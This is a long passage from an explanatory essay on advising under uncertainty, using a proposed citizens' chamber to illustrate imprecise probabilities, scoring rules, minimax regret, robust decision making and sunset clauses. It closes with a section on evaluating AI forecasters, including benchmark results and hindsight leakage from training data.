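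Averaging the three figures to 50 percent loses this information too, and averaging can produce an opinion that nobody holds. Suppose one expert gives each of two events a probability of 1/3, another gives each 2/3, and both consider the events unrelated. The first expert's probability that both events happen is then 1/9, and the second's is 4/9. Averaging the experts' probabilities gives 1/2 for each event and 5/18, or about 28 percent, for both happening. If the events were unrelated, the probability of both happening would be 25 percent, so the averages imply a connection that both experts deny.

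Sets of probabilities also allow people to suspend judgement, which is surprisingly hard with exact probabilities. Chandler gives a general argument for this in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, which we can apply to the chamber. Suppose we know only that the chamber will take between one and four months to consider a bill. If we treat every time in that interval as equally likely, the chance that it takes less than 1.6 months is 20 percent. If the chamber considers bills one after another, the same interval means between 3 and 12 bills a year. If we treat every rate in that range as equally likely, the chance of more than 7.5 bills a year is 50 percent. But 7.5 bills a year is one bill every 1.6 months, so we have two different answers to the same question. Someone who includes both distributions in their set doesn't have to choose between them.

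### The Bayesian objection

Bayesians model a rational person's beliefs as exact probabilities, revised as evidence arrives, and many of them think that advisors who give ranges avoid the hard part of their job. The legislature has to choose, and even postponing the vote is a choice, because it keeps one chamber for now. If the break-even point is 40 percent, voting for the second chamber makes sense only if its chance of success is at least that high, and voting against it only if the chance is no higher. An advisor who says "32 to 68 percent" hasn't judged which side of 40 percent the chance falls on, so somebody else will make that judgement, perhaps without noticing.

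Elga argues that probability ranges also permit foolish choices. Let H be any claim, such as that the chamber will still exist in 25 years. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. Suppose someone who cares only about money knows they will be offered both bets, one right after the other, and will learn nothing about H in between. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5, so refusing both would be foolish.

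Someone who assigns H an exact probability will never refuse both bets. Bet A is attractive if the probability of H is below 60 percent and Bet B if it is above 40 percent, and every number meets at least one of these conditions. But if someone can say only that the probability is between 32 and 68 percent, the expected result of each bet ranges from a loss of $2 to a gain of $7. It seems natural to say that this person may take or refuse either bet. They may then refuse both and give up the $5 that taking both would guarantee.

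Defenders of ranges need a rule that forbids refusing both bets, and Elga considers several. People could bet according to the midpoint of their range, but then a ticket that pays $100 if H is true is worth exactly $50 to them, and the range makes no difference. Refusing Bet A could make them more confident of H, but then they would be changing their minds without evidence, like someone who expects rain because they put on a raincoat. Or refusing Bet A could oblige them to take Bet B. Elga replies that Bet B has the same possible payoffs whether or not anyone offered Bet A first, so a person who cares only about money has no reason to treat it differently. He concludes that perfectly rational people have exact probabilities.

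### What the replies establish

Elga later conceded, in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), that his criticism does not apply to one cautious rule, which tells people to choose the option whose lowest expected result is highest. Someone who follows this rule and looks ahead will see that if they take Bet A, they will also take Bet B and gain $5 for sure, and that if they refuse Bet A, they will also refuse Bet B and get nothing. They therefore take both. Chandler proves that the cautious rule passes a slightly weaker version of Elga's test, which assumes that people know their own beliefs and can predict their own conduct. Several more permissive rules, he proves, fail it.

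People who follow the cautious rule will sometimes pay to avoid relevant information. Ranges can also widen when people learn something, which philosophers call dilation. For example, someone might toss a fair coin out of sight and truthfully report only that it landed heads if the chamber will improve the laws, and tails if it won't. The analysts' probabilities for heads, which were all 50 percent, would then become 68, 50 and 32 percent. Critics find it absurd that a true report should make people so unsure about a fair coin. In *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, Bradley and Steele explore whether a different rule for updating, or limits on which sets are reasonable, would avoid the problem.

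Defenders of ranges can also say that a choice reveals far too little to pin down an exact probability. A vote for the chamber shows at most that the legislature, given its values, puts the chance of success at 40 percent or more. It might not show even that, because people sometimes have to choose before they have made up their minds. A person who is indifferent between two jobs will take whichever offers an extra $10, but an extra $10 usually won't settle the choice for someone who can't decide between them.

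Bayesians have a good reply to the complaint that exact numbers hide the weight of evidence. They can also say how far new evidence would move a number. Someone who starts out considering every possible bias of a coin equally likely gives the first toss a 50 percent chance of heads, and raises this to 67 percent for the next toss after seeing one head. After 50 heads and 50 tails, the estimate is again 50 percent, but one more head raises it only to 50.5 percent.

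Elga's argument is about how a perfectly rational person chooses, but an advisor usually doesn't make the choice. Here the legislature does, and its members may have their own views about capture. The objection is still right that they need to know which judgement their vote depends on. The advisor should therefore give a best estimate as well as the range, explain why the two ends differ, and point out that the break-even chance of 40 percent lies between them. This doesn't settle which decision rule the legislature should use.

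### Separate scales for likelihood and confidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses one scale for likelihood and another for confidence. On the likelihood scale, "very likely" means a probability of 90 to 100 percent, "likely" means 66 to 100 percent, and "about as likely as not" means 33 to 66 percent. The confidence scale has five levels, from very low to very high, based on how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. On these scales, a well-tested coin is about as likely as not to land heads, with very high confidence. The new chamber is also about as likely as not to produce better laws, but with low confidence.

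Readers often misjudge likelihood terms given without numbers. David Budescu and colleagues (2014) surveyed people in 24 countries and found that they took the IPCC's likelihood terms to mean probabilities closer to 50 percent than intended. Printing the numbers next to the words reduced the error.

Stating a likelihood and a confidence level together can confuse readers. If an advisor says "very likely, low confidence", a reader may wonder whether the 90 percent implied by "very likely" already allows for the doubt. A Bayesian would say that it should. The clearest solution is to use "low confidence" to mean that the advisor expects the probability to change a lot as evidence arrives. (Only testing can show whether an AI system's stated confidence means anything.) It also helps to report evidence and agreement separately, because experts can agree even when they have very little evidence.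 Many American economists in the 1990s agreed about the euro largely because they used the same theory.

### Breaking a verdict into claims

The claim "The chamber will improve the laws" combines several predictions and is too vague to score. An advisor can instead list the predictions separately and note when each could be checked.

| Claim about the chamber | Checkable | Chance | Evidence | Agreement |
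|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least a fifth of the people drawn agree to serve | In 5 years | 40–70% | Medium | Medium |
| The elected chamber accepts at least ten of its amendments a year | In 5 years | 50–75% | Limited | Medium |
| An official inquiry finds that members sold their votes | In 25 years | 15–40% | Limited | Low |
| It still exists with at least its original powers | In 25 years | 45–75% | Limited | Medium |
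| More people trust parliament than before it began | In 25 years | 30–65% | Limited | Low |
| More people trust parliament than if there were still one chamber | Perhaps never | 35–70% | Limited | Low |
| The laws are better than they would have been | Perhaps never | 32–68% | Limited | Low |

Of the two claims about trust, the first is a state forecast, which a survey can settle, and the second is an effect forecast. The legislature is asking about the claims in the last two rows, and good results on the five-year claims would be only modest evidence for those. The early claims are still worth including because they test whether the advisor understands how the chamber works. If hardly anyone agrees to serve, the members will be unrepresentative, which weakens the case for choosing them by lot.

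The chance that several claims are all true depends on how they are related. Suppose that success requires the chamber to keep its powers and to avoid capture, and that each has a 60 percent chance. If the two are unrelated, the chance of both is 36 percent. But they may well be related, since parties have less reason to weaken a chamber they control. For two claims with probabilities p and q, the chance that both are true is at least p + q − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of p and q. Here it lies between 20 and 60 percent. An advisor who reports 36 percent has assumed that the two are unrelated, which the evidence doesn't support.

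### Scoring a forecast when no outcome will arrive

Nobody can score the claims in the last two rows of the table against an outcome. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes scoring them against other people's forecasts. The organiser recruits people with strong records on ordinary forecasting questions and divides them into two teams that can't communicate. Each person then predicts the other team's median forecast, and earns more the closer the prediction is.

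To estimate a policy's effect, Karger and colleagues ask people to imagine that the policy begins at once while everything else stays the same, and compare this with a baseline forecast. Asking instead how much people will trust parliament if the country adopts the chamber, and how much if it doesn't, can give a misleading estimate of the chamber's effect. Countries may be more likely to try such a reform when trust is already collapsing. If so, forecasts of trust could be lower with the chamber than without it, even from forecasters who think it helps.

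Reciprocal scoring relies on the truth being the easiest thing to agree on. If each forecaster expects the others to study the question seriously, studying it seriously is the best way to predict their answers and win the prize. But if they all expect one another to answer zero, they will all answer zero and win the prize anyway. Karger and colleagues show that this agreement can't last if people know that at least one participant always makes an honest effort, everyone who does the work expects the others to reach the same answer, and the prize justifies the effort.

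One way to get forecasts on questions whose answers can't be checked is to reward people for matching a panel of superforecasters. A study in June 2021 tested this method on questions that could be checked. It asked 1,284 paid volunteers to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as oil prices, temperatures and COVID-19 cases. A randomly chosen third competed for prizes for accuracy, another third competed for prizes for matching the panel, and the rest knew that nobody would score them. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate and both beat the third. On a measure that covered the whole range of outcomes people considered likely, the group rewarded for matching the panel did slightly worse than the group rewarded for accuracy. All the forecasts were for less than four weeks ahead.

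In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen highly accurate forecasters estimated how 13 policies and combinations of policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. They expected a combination of compulsory masks, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to reduce deaths the most, and a $20 billion prize for a vaccine to reduce them the least. Later research supported the forecasters' view that bans on large gatherings did little, but several studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had considered the best single policy. Karger and colleagues suggest that the difference may be due to how strict the orders were.

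The same forecasters badly underestimated the epidemic. Their median forecast for 2020 was about 280,000 deaths, but the country reported almost 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Reciprocal scoring can't detect this kind of mistake when both teams make it. Suppose the truth is θ, both teams share an error b, and they also make separate errors e₁ and e₂. Their medians are θ + b + e₁ and θ + b + e₂, so the gap between them is e₁ − e₂, which doesn't depend on b. The model that Karger and colleagues use to justify the method assumes that b is zero.

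With the chamber, both teams would read the same few studies of citizens' assemblies, so they would quite likely make the same error. Two teams of American economists in the 1990s would probably have predicted each other's views on the euro very well. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend the method for long-range questions, though they acknowledge that the gains in knowledge might be modest and limited to the next one to five years.

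One partial remedy is to recruit panels that start from different theories. Karger and colleagues describe a related proposal by Peter Scoblic and others, in which forecasters predict what adherents of each of four schools of thought about China would say. For the chamber, one panel could be political scientists who favour choosing legislators by lot, and another could be political scientists who think parties and elections are essential to accountability. If both panels expected capture within 25 years, that would be better evidence than agreement between two panels with the same assumptions, though both could still be wrong.

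## How to compare options and keep a choice open to revision

After the advisor has stated the uncertainty about the citizens' chamber, the legislature still has to choose. It could entrench the chamber by making the rule that creates it harder to change than an ordinary law. It could set up a 15-year trial, after which the chamber would close unless the legislature renewed it. Or it could keep the present system. The table gives invented payoffs in three futures, relative to keeping the present system.

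| Option | Works well | Little effect | Captured by a faction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrench the chamber | 100 | −5 | −80 |
| 15-year trial | 60 | −10 | −30 |
| Keep the present system | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the chamber works well, a trial brings less benefit than entrenching it, because people put less effort into something that may close. But a trial limits the harm if the chamber is captured, because the chamber would expire. If the chamber has little effect, a trial costs slightly more than entrenching it, because the country also has to pay for a review.

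### Three rules, three answers

Suppose the chances of the three futures are 40, 40 and 20 percent. The expected value of entrenching is 0.4 × 100 − 0.4 × 5 − 0.2 × 80 = 22. The trial is worth 14 and the present system 0, so a legislature that maximises expected value should entrench the chamber.

A legislature that wants the best worst case should keep the present system, whose worst result is 0, compared with −80 and −30 for the other two options. Economists call this rule maximin.

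Minimax regret gives a third answer, the trial. An option's regret in a given future is how far it falls short of the best option for that future. The rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest.

| Option | Regret if it works well | Regret if little effect | Regret if captured | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entrench the chamber | 0 | 5 | 80 | 80 |
| 15-year trial | 40 | 10 | 30 | 40 |
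| Keep the present system | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The advisor can at least work out how much the choice depends on the probabilities that, according to critics of expected value, nobody can measure. If the chance of success stays at 40 percent and c is the chance of capture, entrenching is worth 37 − 75c and the trial is worth 18 − 20c. Entrenching is better only if c is below 19/55, or about 35 percent. The three analysts who assessed the chamber put capture at 20, 40 and 60 percent, so they would disagree about the choice even if they agreed about the chance of success.

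Treating the futures as equally likely doesn't help, because the result depends on how we divide them. The trial would win by 6.7 to 5, but if we count capture by a party and capture by lobbyists as separate futures, both reforms have negative expected values and the present system wins.

Maximin needs no probabilities, but an advisor who used it would reject the trial even if the chance of capture were one in a million. The result also depends on the baseline. If outcomes are scored as differences from the present system, that system scores zero in every future, however badly it works. But a faction can capture a single elected chamber too, and a second chamber might then be the only protection. If the advisor instead scored how well the country was governed in each future, the worst case might well occur under the present system.

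The option chosen by minimax regret can change when somebody adds another that nobody will choose, as the statistician Herman Chernoff pointed out in 1954. Suppose a radical proposes abolishing the elected chamber and letting the randomly chosen citizens rule alone, with payoffs of 150, −20 and −200. This plan's largest regret is 200, so the legislature rejects it. But the best possible result if the citizens do well is now 150, which raises the trial's largest regret from 40 to 90. Entrenching is now the recommended choice because its largest regret is still 80.

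Leonard Savage, the statistician who developed the rule, described other faults in it. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) reports that he thought it could be too sensitive to unlikely disasters. When a group uses the rule, a view also counts the same however many members hold it, and members can manipulate the result by lying about the weight they give to a possible future.

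A recent proposal softens the rule. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, give each future s a weight μ(s) between 0 and 1 for how fully it belongs on the list of possibilities. Unlike probabilities, the weights need not add up to one. The legislature would choose the option c with the smallest value of

max over s of μ(s) × (best payoff in s − payoff of c in s).

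If success gets a weight of 1 and capture less than 0.5, entrenching has the smallest weighted regret. Dominitz and Manski also give a weight to outcomes nobody has listed, and assume limits on how much better one option could be than another in them. Suppose these unlisted outcomes get a weight of 0.5 and always favour the present system. The legislature should then keep that system only if an unlisted outcome could make either reform more than 200 units worse, because 0.5 × 200 equals the regret of missing a success. People who say "better safe than sorry" rarely state how bad a surprise they have in mind, but they would need to state it to use this calculation.

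None of the rules is clearly right for every choice. An advisor should show the legislature how the answer changes with the rule, and give the 35 percent threshold so that members can debate capture rather than decision theory.

### Robust Decision Making

Real choices involve far more than three options and three futures. Robust Decision Making, which Lempert and colleagues developed at the research organisation RAND, uses computers to compare strategies across hundreds to millions of futures. Analysts look for a strategy that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives in most of those futures, as judged by people with different values. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes the aim as better decisions rather than better predictions.

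The analysts begin by asking the people involved for four lists: the actions they could take, the uncertainties they can't control, the standards they will use to judge the results, and the possible relationships among these three. For the chamber, the actions would include limits on lobbying, and the uncertainties would include how many citizens agree to serve. The analysts then write a program that calculates the result of any strategy in any future. They want it to produce the widest range of plausible futures, even at the risk of including some impossible ones.

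Next the analysts calculate each strategy's regret in each future, by each standard, and plot the results. People study the plots and suggest a strategy that looks robust. The computer searches for futures in which the strategy fails, and people improve the strategy or think of surprises to add to the program. They repeat this until they have a strategy they can accept and a description of the futures in which it would still do badly.

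Lempert and colleagues tried this on the problem of how to combine economic growth with a healthy environment over the twenty-first century. No strategy that fixed policy in advance was robust. The most promising one set environmental targets for ten years ahead and adjusted policy every year to meet them, unless the cost became too high. A legislature could treat the chamber similarly. If the trial failed mainly in futures where lobbyists spent heavily and few citizens agreed to serve, the law could treat those conditions as early signs of failure and bring the review forward when they appeared.

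The method can be no better than its program, and Lempert and colleagues say it is most vulnerable when the futures are not diverse enough. If the delegates in Philadelphia had written such a program in 1787, it would probably have left out national parties, and running it more times would not have added them. Lempert and colleagues also say that not everyone wants robustness. People who consider the present order unjust may care more about a rare chance to overturn it than about doing tolerably in most futures.

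Writing the program is also slow. Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) had a language model turn plain descriptions of two invented problems, a polluted lake and an electricity market, into working programs. The programs were acceptable after people checked and corrected a few versions. Pei and colleagues regard language models as aids to such planning, not as planners.

In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) built 100 models of the climate and the economy from published parts. They found the best emissions path in each model, then tested all 100 paths in all 100 models. The path with the smallest maximum regret ended net carbon dioxide emissions in 2050, nearly thirty years earlier than the path that maximised expected welfare when the models were treated as equally likely. Minimising maximum regret favoured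 the faster path because emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much caused, on average, about four times as much regret as emitting the same amount too little.

Rennels and colleagues also tried minimising average regret, and got almost the same path until 2050. This is puzzling because the path with the lowest average regret should also have the highest average welfare, since the best attainable result in a given future does not depend on which path we assess. The difference presumably comes from the limited list of candidate paths or from how they measured regret. Their paths never change as people learn more, so the study tests robustness but not the adaptation that Lempert and colleagues consider central.

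### How cautious should a constitution be?

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the constitutional theorists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock approach the same choice by imagining people who pick rules that will last so long that nobody can tell who will benefit. Behind this veil of uncertainty, each person has reason to weigh the harm that others' decisions might do them against the time and effort spent bargaining. Requiring more people to agree reduces the expected harm but prolongs the bargaining. Suppose that requiring 50 percent of the votes brings 30 units of expected harm and 5 of bargaining effort, 67 percent brings 12 and 10, and 80 percent brings 6 and 25. The totals are 35, 22 and 31, so two-thirds is the best of these thresholds for, say, abolishing the chamber.

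A short trial leaves people less uncertain about how a choice will affect them. Party leaders can guess who will be in power over the next 15 years better than over the next hundred, so they may design a temporary chamber to suit themselves. But people can sometimes predict their interests over a long horizon too, as in 1787, when the delegates from slaveholding states knew what their region would want.

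Adrian Vermeule, in *The Constitution of Risk* (2014), criticises constitutions designed mainly to prevent the worst abuses of power. He argues that precautions have risks of their own, and that designers should weigh the risks on all sides. France's 1848 constitution, for example, banned immediate re-election as a precaution against a president who wouldn't leave, but the ban gave Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte a reason to seize power before his term ended. In July 1851 the assembly voted by 446 to 278 for a revision that might have let him stand again, but the constitution required a three-quarters majority. Bonaparte carried out his coup that December. Vermeule's critics can reply that weighing all the risks requires probabilities that nobody has, and that officials who want more power will always find reasons to think the danger small.

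The philosopher Karl Popper wanted reformers to change one institution at a time and watch for mistakes. He argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* that if they redesign a whole society at once, they can't tell which change caused which result. Piecemeal reforms didn't have to be small, and Popper thought they could include constitutional reform. Elster complained that such caution rules out many valuable reforms, but a trial of the chamber across a whole country would fit Popper's advice and would also be the sort of large, long experiment that Elster thought informative.

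### A test for status quo bias

Legislators may prefer the present system only because they are used to it. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other. Each group chose among six combinations of price and reliability. About 60 percent of those with the more reliable service chose to keep it, and under 6 percent chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. But 58 percent of those with the less reliable service also chose to keep it, and under 6 percent chose the more reliable one.

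Bostrom and Ord's reversal test applies to anything that can go up or down. If people say increasing it would be bad, an adviser can ask whether decreasing it would be good. If they think both would be bad, they should explain why the present level happens to be the best. For example, someone who thinks a second chamber would put too many checks on the elected one should say whether the country would be better off with fewer checks than it has now.

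People can often give a good answer. Bostrom and Ord accept that a change may cost more than it is worth, as when a country considers switching to metric units, or that its risks may exceed its likely benefits. They therefore propose a double reversal test, which we can apply to the chamber. Suppose the newspapers that expose badly written laws go bankrupt, and the legislature creates the chamber to do the job instead. Years later, the newspapers recover. If nobody would want to abolish the chamber then, that is a reason to create it now, even though the newspapers are still exposing bad laws.

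The double test is less convincing for institutions than for Bostrom and Ord's own example, a safe treatment that raises intelligence. By the time the newspapers recover, the country has already paid to set up the chamber, and its members and staff have an interest in keeping it. A decision not to abolish it therefore doesn't show that creating it was worth the cost. Clarke (2016) argues in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* that the original test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord think. Bostrom and Ord themselves suggest that it may change fewer minds about economic policy. The original test works best on details such as the length of the trial. An advisor who recommends 15 years should be able to say why 10 and 20 would be worse.

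### Should laws expire?

In September 1789 Jefferson argued in *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use it but not bind the next. He used a French table of 23,994 deaths to calculate that half of the people over 21 at any time would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this up to 19 years, which he took as the length of a generation, and concluded that every constitution, law and public debt should expire after that long.

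Jefferson argued that laws should expire automatically because repeal is much harder than it sounds. He expected people to object that each generation could repeal the laws it disliked, and he replied that representation is unequal, factions take over public councils, and bribery and private interests lead legislators astray. If a law expires automatically, its opponents don't have to overcome these obstacles.

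Madison answered in February 1790 that the same obstacles would get in the way of renewing good laws. He feared that regular revision would create factions that might not otherwise exist, and that the country could be left without a government when a constitution expired. If property rights depended on renewal, property would lose value as the date approached, and people would have less reason to work steadily. A constitution that kept changing would never gain the respect that comes with age. He also didn't accept that the dead can't bind the living, since the living inherit improvements as well as debts, and some debts, such as those from repelling an invasion, benefit people not yet born.

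Jefferson and Madison were both right about the obstacles to repealing and renewing laws. Suppose that three bodies must approve any new law, and that each independently has a 70 percent chance of agreeing to repeal a bad law or renew a good one. All three agree only 34 percent of the time, so a bad law without an expiry date has a 66 percent chance of surviving an attempt to repeal it, and a good law with an expiry date has a 66 percent chance of lapsing. Expiry therefore makes sense when keeping a bad law would do more harm than losing a good one, as with emergency powers. It makes less sense for a whole constitution, because the gap between governments that Madison described would be a disaster.

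### Two choices that voters revisited

New Zealand changed its voting system in stages. Under the old system, each district elected one member of parliament, and in 1978 and 1981 the Labour Party won more votes than the National Party but fewer seats. In 1986 a royal commission recommended a mixed system that would match each party's seats to its share of the vote. In a non-binding referendum in 1992, almost 85 percent of voters wanted a change, and about 70 percent preferred the mixed system to three alternatives. A binding referendum in 1993 offered only the mixed system and the old one, and the mixed system won by 54 percent to 46. New Zealand held its first election under the new system in 1996, and voters chose to keep it in 2011, by 58 percent to 42.

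The timing of the referendum may have mattered. The first coalition took about two months to negotiate and broke up in 1998, and polls in the late 1990s suggested that many voters wanted the old system back. A referendum then might have ended the new system because of transitional effects. The 2011 result isn't decisive either, since by then people had grown used to the system.

The United States reversed a much more firmly entrenched choice. The Eighteenth Amendment banned the manufacture, sale and transport of alcoholic drinks from January 1920. Repealing it required two-thirds of each house of Congress and three-quarters of the states, so 13 of the 48 states could have blocked repeal. In 1930 Morris Sheppard, a senator who had helped write the amendment, said repeal was as likely as a hummingbird flying to Mars with the Washington Monument tied to its tail. Repeal took effect in December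 1933.

Early evidence about Prohibition was misleading. Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel (1991) estimated that alcohol consumption fell at first to about 30 percent of its previous level, but rose to 60 or 70 percent within several years. By 1933 everybody could see the illegal trade and its violence, and governments short of money in the Depression wanted to tax alcohol again. Congress sent the repeal to specially elected state conventions because many people thought the temperance movement had too much influence over state legislatures. Details are easier to correct if they are left out of a constitution. Congress could legalise weak beer before the conventions had finished because the definition of an intoxicating drink was in an ordinary law.

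Prohibition is the only amendment Americans have repealed, and its harms were unusually visible, so it is poor evidence that entrenched mistakes are easy to undo. But entrenched institutions can still change. In a 2017 article in the American Academy of Arts & Sciences' *Bulletin*, the political scientist George Tsebelis explains that the harder a constitution is to amend, the more freely judges can reinterpret it, because politicians can't agree on an amendment to overrule them. Brutus predicted something close to this. Tsebelis also notes that Mexico and Brazil have each passed close to a hundred amendments since 1990 despite strict rules. Across 92 democracies, he finds that longer constitutions are amended more often than their rules would suggest, perhaps because their drafters locked in too many details.

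### Option value against commitment

Option value is the worth of being able to change course after learning more. We can calculate it for the chamber by splitting the trial's payoffs into two periods and setting aside 5 units for the review.

| Future | First 15 years | Later years, if the chamber continues |
|---|---|---|
| Works well | 25 | 40 |
| Little effect | −5 | 0 |
| Captured | −25 | −50 |

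If the legislature had to decide at the start whether to keep the chamber after 15 years, its best plan would be to keep it, with an expected value of 9. If it could wait and close the chamber only if it had been captured, the expected value would be 19. The option value is therefore 10. Subtracting 5 for the review leaves 14, the trial's expected value in the original table.

This assumes the review never makes a mistake. Suppose it detects a share *a* of captured chambers and wrongly closes a share *b* of those that work well. Its net value is 10*a* − 16*b* − 5. A review that detects 80 percent of captures and wrongly closes 10 percent of good chambers is worth 1.4 units. If it wrongly closes 20 percent instead, it is worth −0.2 units, and the country would do better without it. Since evidence about institutions builds up slowly, an advisor shouldn't assume a review will be accurate just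 because the law requires one.

In this example, entrenching still has a higher expected value than the trial (22 against 14) because a successful chamber is worth 100 if people believe it will last but only 65, before the cost of the review, if they think it might close. Capable citizens might not interrupt their careers to join a temporary body, and parties that disliked it could refuse to cooperate until it expired.

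Some institutions depend on such beliefs much more than the chamber would. In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained why governments have trouble keeping inflation low. Once workers have agreed their wages, a government can raise employment for a while by letting prices rise faster than it promised. Workers know this, so they demand higher wages in advance, and the country gets higher inflation with no gain in employment. A central bank that politicians can't easily overrule makes a promise of low inflation believable. The promise would be less believable if everyone knew the bank's independence was due to expire, as the 20-year charters of the early American national banks did. Minority rights likewise give little protection if they can lapse when a majority turns hostile.

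Lempert and colleagues generally favour adaptive strategies, but they accept that inflexibility can force concessions from others and that decision makers sometimes pretend to be adaptive to put off hard choices. They also point out that a democracy can correct its mistakes only if its constitution stops the government from silencing minorities or ignoring elections. Those protections have to be hard to change so that people can still revise other rules.

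Another objection is that trials may be harder to reverse than they look. The chamber's members and staff would want to keep it, and a faction that had captured it would fight hardest. Let q be the chance that a captured chamber survives its expiry date. The trial's expected value is then 14 − 10q, and its regret if the chamber is captured is 30 + 50q. If q is 0.5, the trial is worth 9 and its largest regret is 55, which is still lower than that of the other options. If q is 1, the trial's largest regret is 80, the same as for entrenching, and its expected value is only 4.

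New Zealand's experience suggests this is a real danger. The law that introduced the mixed system required a review by a parliamentary committee, whose members had won their seats under that system. In 2001 the committee did not recommend another referendum. Voters got one in 2011 only because the National Party had promised it before the 2008 election. A legislature that wants a real trial should therefore set the date of the final vote at the start, keep the chamber out of the decision on its future, and write down what evidence would count as success. Holding a referendum on that date would also address part of Madison's objection, because no single body could end a good chamber by refusing to renew it.

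A trial suits the chamber fairly well, because much of its work would be visible and its members would serve only two years anyway. A trial would suit an independent central bank badly, but a legislature can entrench the bank's independence and leave details such as reserve requirements to ordinary law. The right to vote should not be granted on a trial basis. The Swiss cantons that let women vote early gave the other cantons evidence to learn from, without setting the right to expire after 15 years unless the results were good.

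## How to test an AI advisor on past choices

A legislature that asks an AI system about the citizens' chamber needs a way to judge the system's advice. Most of the available evidence comes from forecasting contests, where AI systems now roughly match the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within weeks or months.

### Scores over weeks and months

ForecastBench is an ongoing contest between AI systems and superforecasters, with some questions about data series such as share prices and others taken from prediction markets. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.101 for the best model at the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for the superforecasters. By July 2026 the gap had almost gone. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*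 reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system, which ranked highest, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters last took part in 2024, so AI systems that keep improving are compared with a human score from that year. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute agrees that the comparison becomes less reliable with time. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) raises another problem with market questions, for which ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price. It found that 442 entrants scored worse than they would have by copying that price, and that no entrant, human or AI, demonstrably beat it.

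The forecasting website Metaculus avoids the frozen baseline by giving professionals and AI bots the same questions in the same season. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score against the professionals is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability),

using the probabilities each side gave to what actually happened. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of the ten best bots averaged −0.26, compared with −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. A score of −20 means giving the actual outcome about 18 percent less probability than the professionals did. A score of −0.26 means about 0.3 percent less, which is well within the range of chance. The top four individual forecasters were still human.

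### Why months say little about generations

These contests score state forecasts, and much of the skill is in finding recent news and weighing it sensibly. An advisor on a constitution has to make effect forecasts about a period that no news covers yet.

A good short-range record would still be useful if advisors who judge well over months also tended to judge well over generations. Suppose the correlation between the two skills is r. If an advisor is z standard deviations above average over months, our best guess is that it is r × z standard deviations above average over generations. Nobody has measured r for institutions, but if it were 0.2, an advisor with z = 2 would be expected to be only 0.4 standard deviations above average over generations.

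In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) use simulated worlds to supply the counterfactuals that real history lacks. They run a simulation to a certain point, give language models a written report on it, and ask them what will happen next. They then replay the simulation 1,000 times with different random events, with or without an intervention, to estimate the true probabilities.

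One simulation was a strategy game with five rival civilisations. On questions whose true probability was between 5 and 95 percent, none of the 24 models beat a base rate taken from other games. The average error in forecasts of quantities more than doubled when the models forecast 150 turns ahead instead of 30. When Lee and colleagues revealed a fact about the later game, the models usually revised their forecasts in the right direction but by the wrong amount. In a city simulation, every model overestimated the probability of rare events, with average forecasts of 5 to 30 percent for events that happened 1.5 percent of the time.

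The models did better when they predicted how many people in a simulated epidemic would catch the disease after a vaccination campaign. All 23 models that answered every question beat a benchmark that left out the vaccine. But when the simulation had no vaccine, only 7 of 24 beat the standard textbook equations for an epidemic. Like the nuclear specialists, the models seem to do best when the mechanism is well understood. Lee and colleagues used the lowest reasoning settings they could, so the models might do better at higher ones.

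### Hindsight in the training text

If a test asks an AI system in 2026 whether Hamilton's electors will use their own judgement, the system will probably answer correctly because its training text includes two centuries of books about what the electors did. It will probably also answer correctly about the Federal Reserve in 1913, because its training text covers what happened there too.

Telling the system to ignore what happened later doesn't solve the problem. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models 477 questions from forecasting contests and told them to use only knowledge from before January 2023. Some questions had resolved before the models' training text ended, and others afterwards. The models would have done equally well on both groups if the instruction had worked, but it closed only 48 percent of the gap between the two groups.

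The later questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues compared two models on questions that resolved in late 2024, a period covered by DeepSeek-V3.2's training text but not by GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.136 compared with 0.204 for GPT-5.1, although the two were about equally accurate on questions that resolved after both models' training text ended.

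Reading the models' explanations would not have exposed the problem. Models trained to reason at length benefited more from hindsight than the other models did, even though their explanations were almost 99 percent free of references to later events. The instruction worked least well on politics and geopolitics, where it closed only a third of the gap, perhaps because people write so much about famous political events. If that is the reason, it would work even less well on the American constitution. Changing the names would not help much, since a model could recognise thirteen former colonies from the details that make the question worth asking.

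### Models that stop in 1930 or earlier

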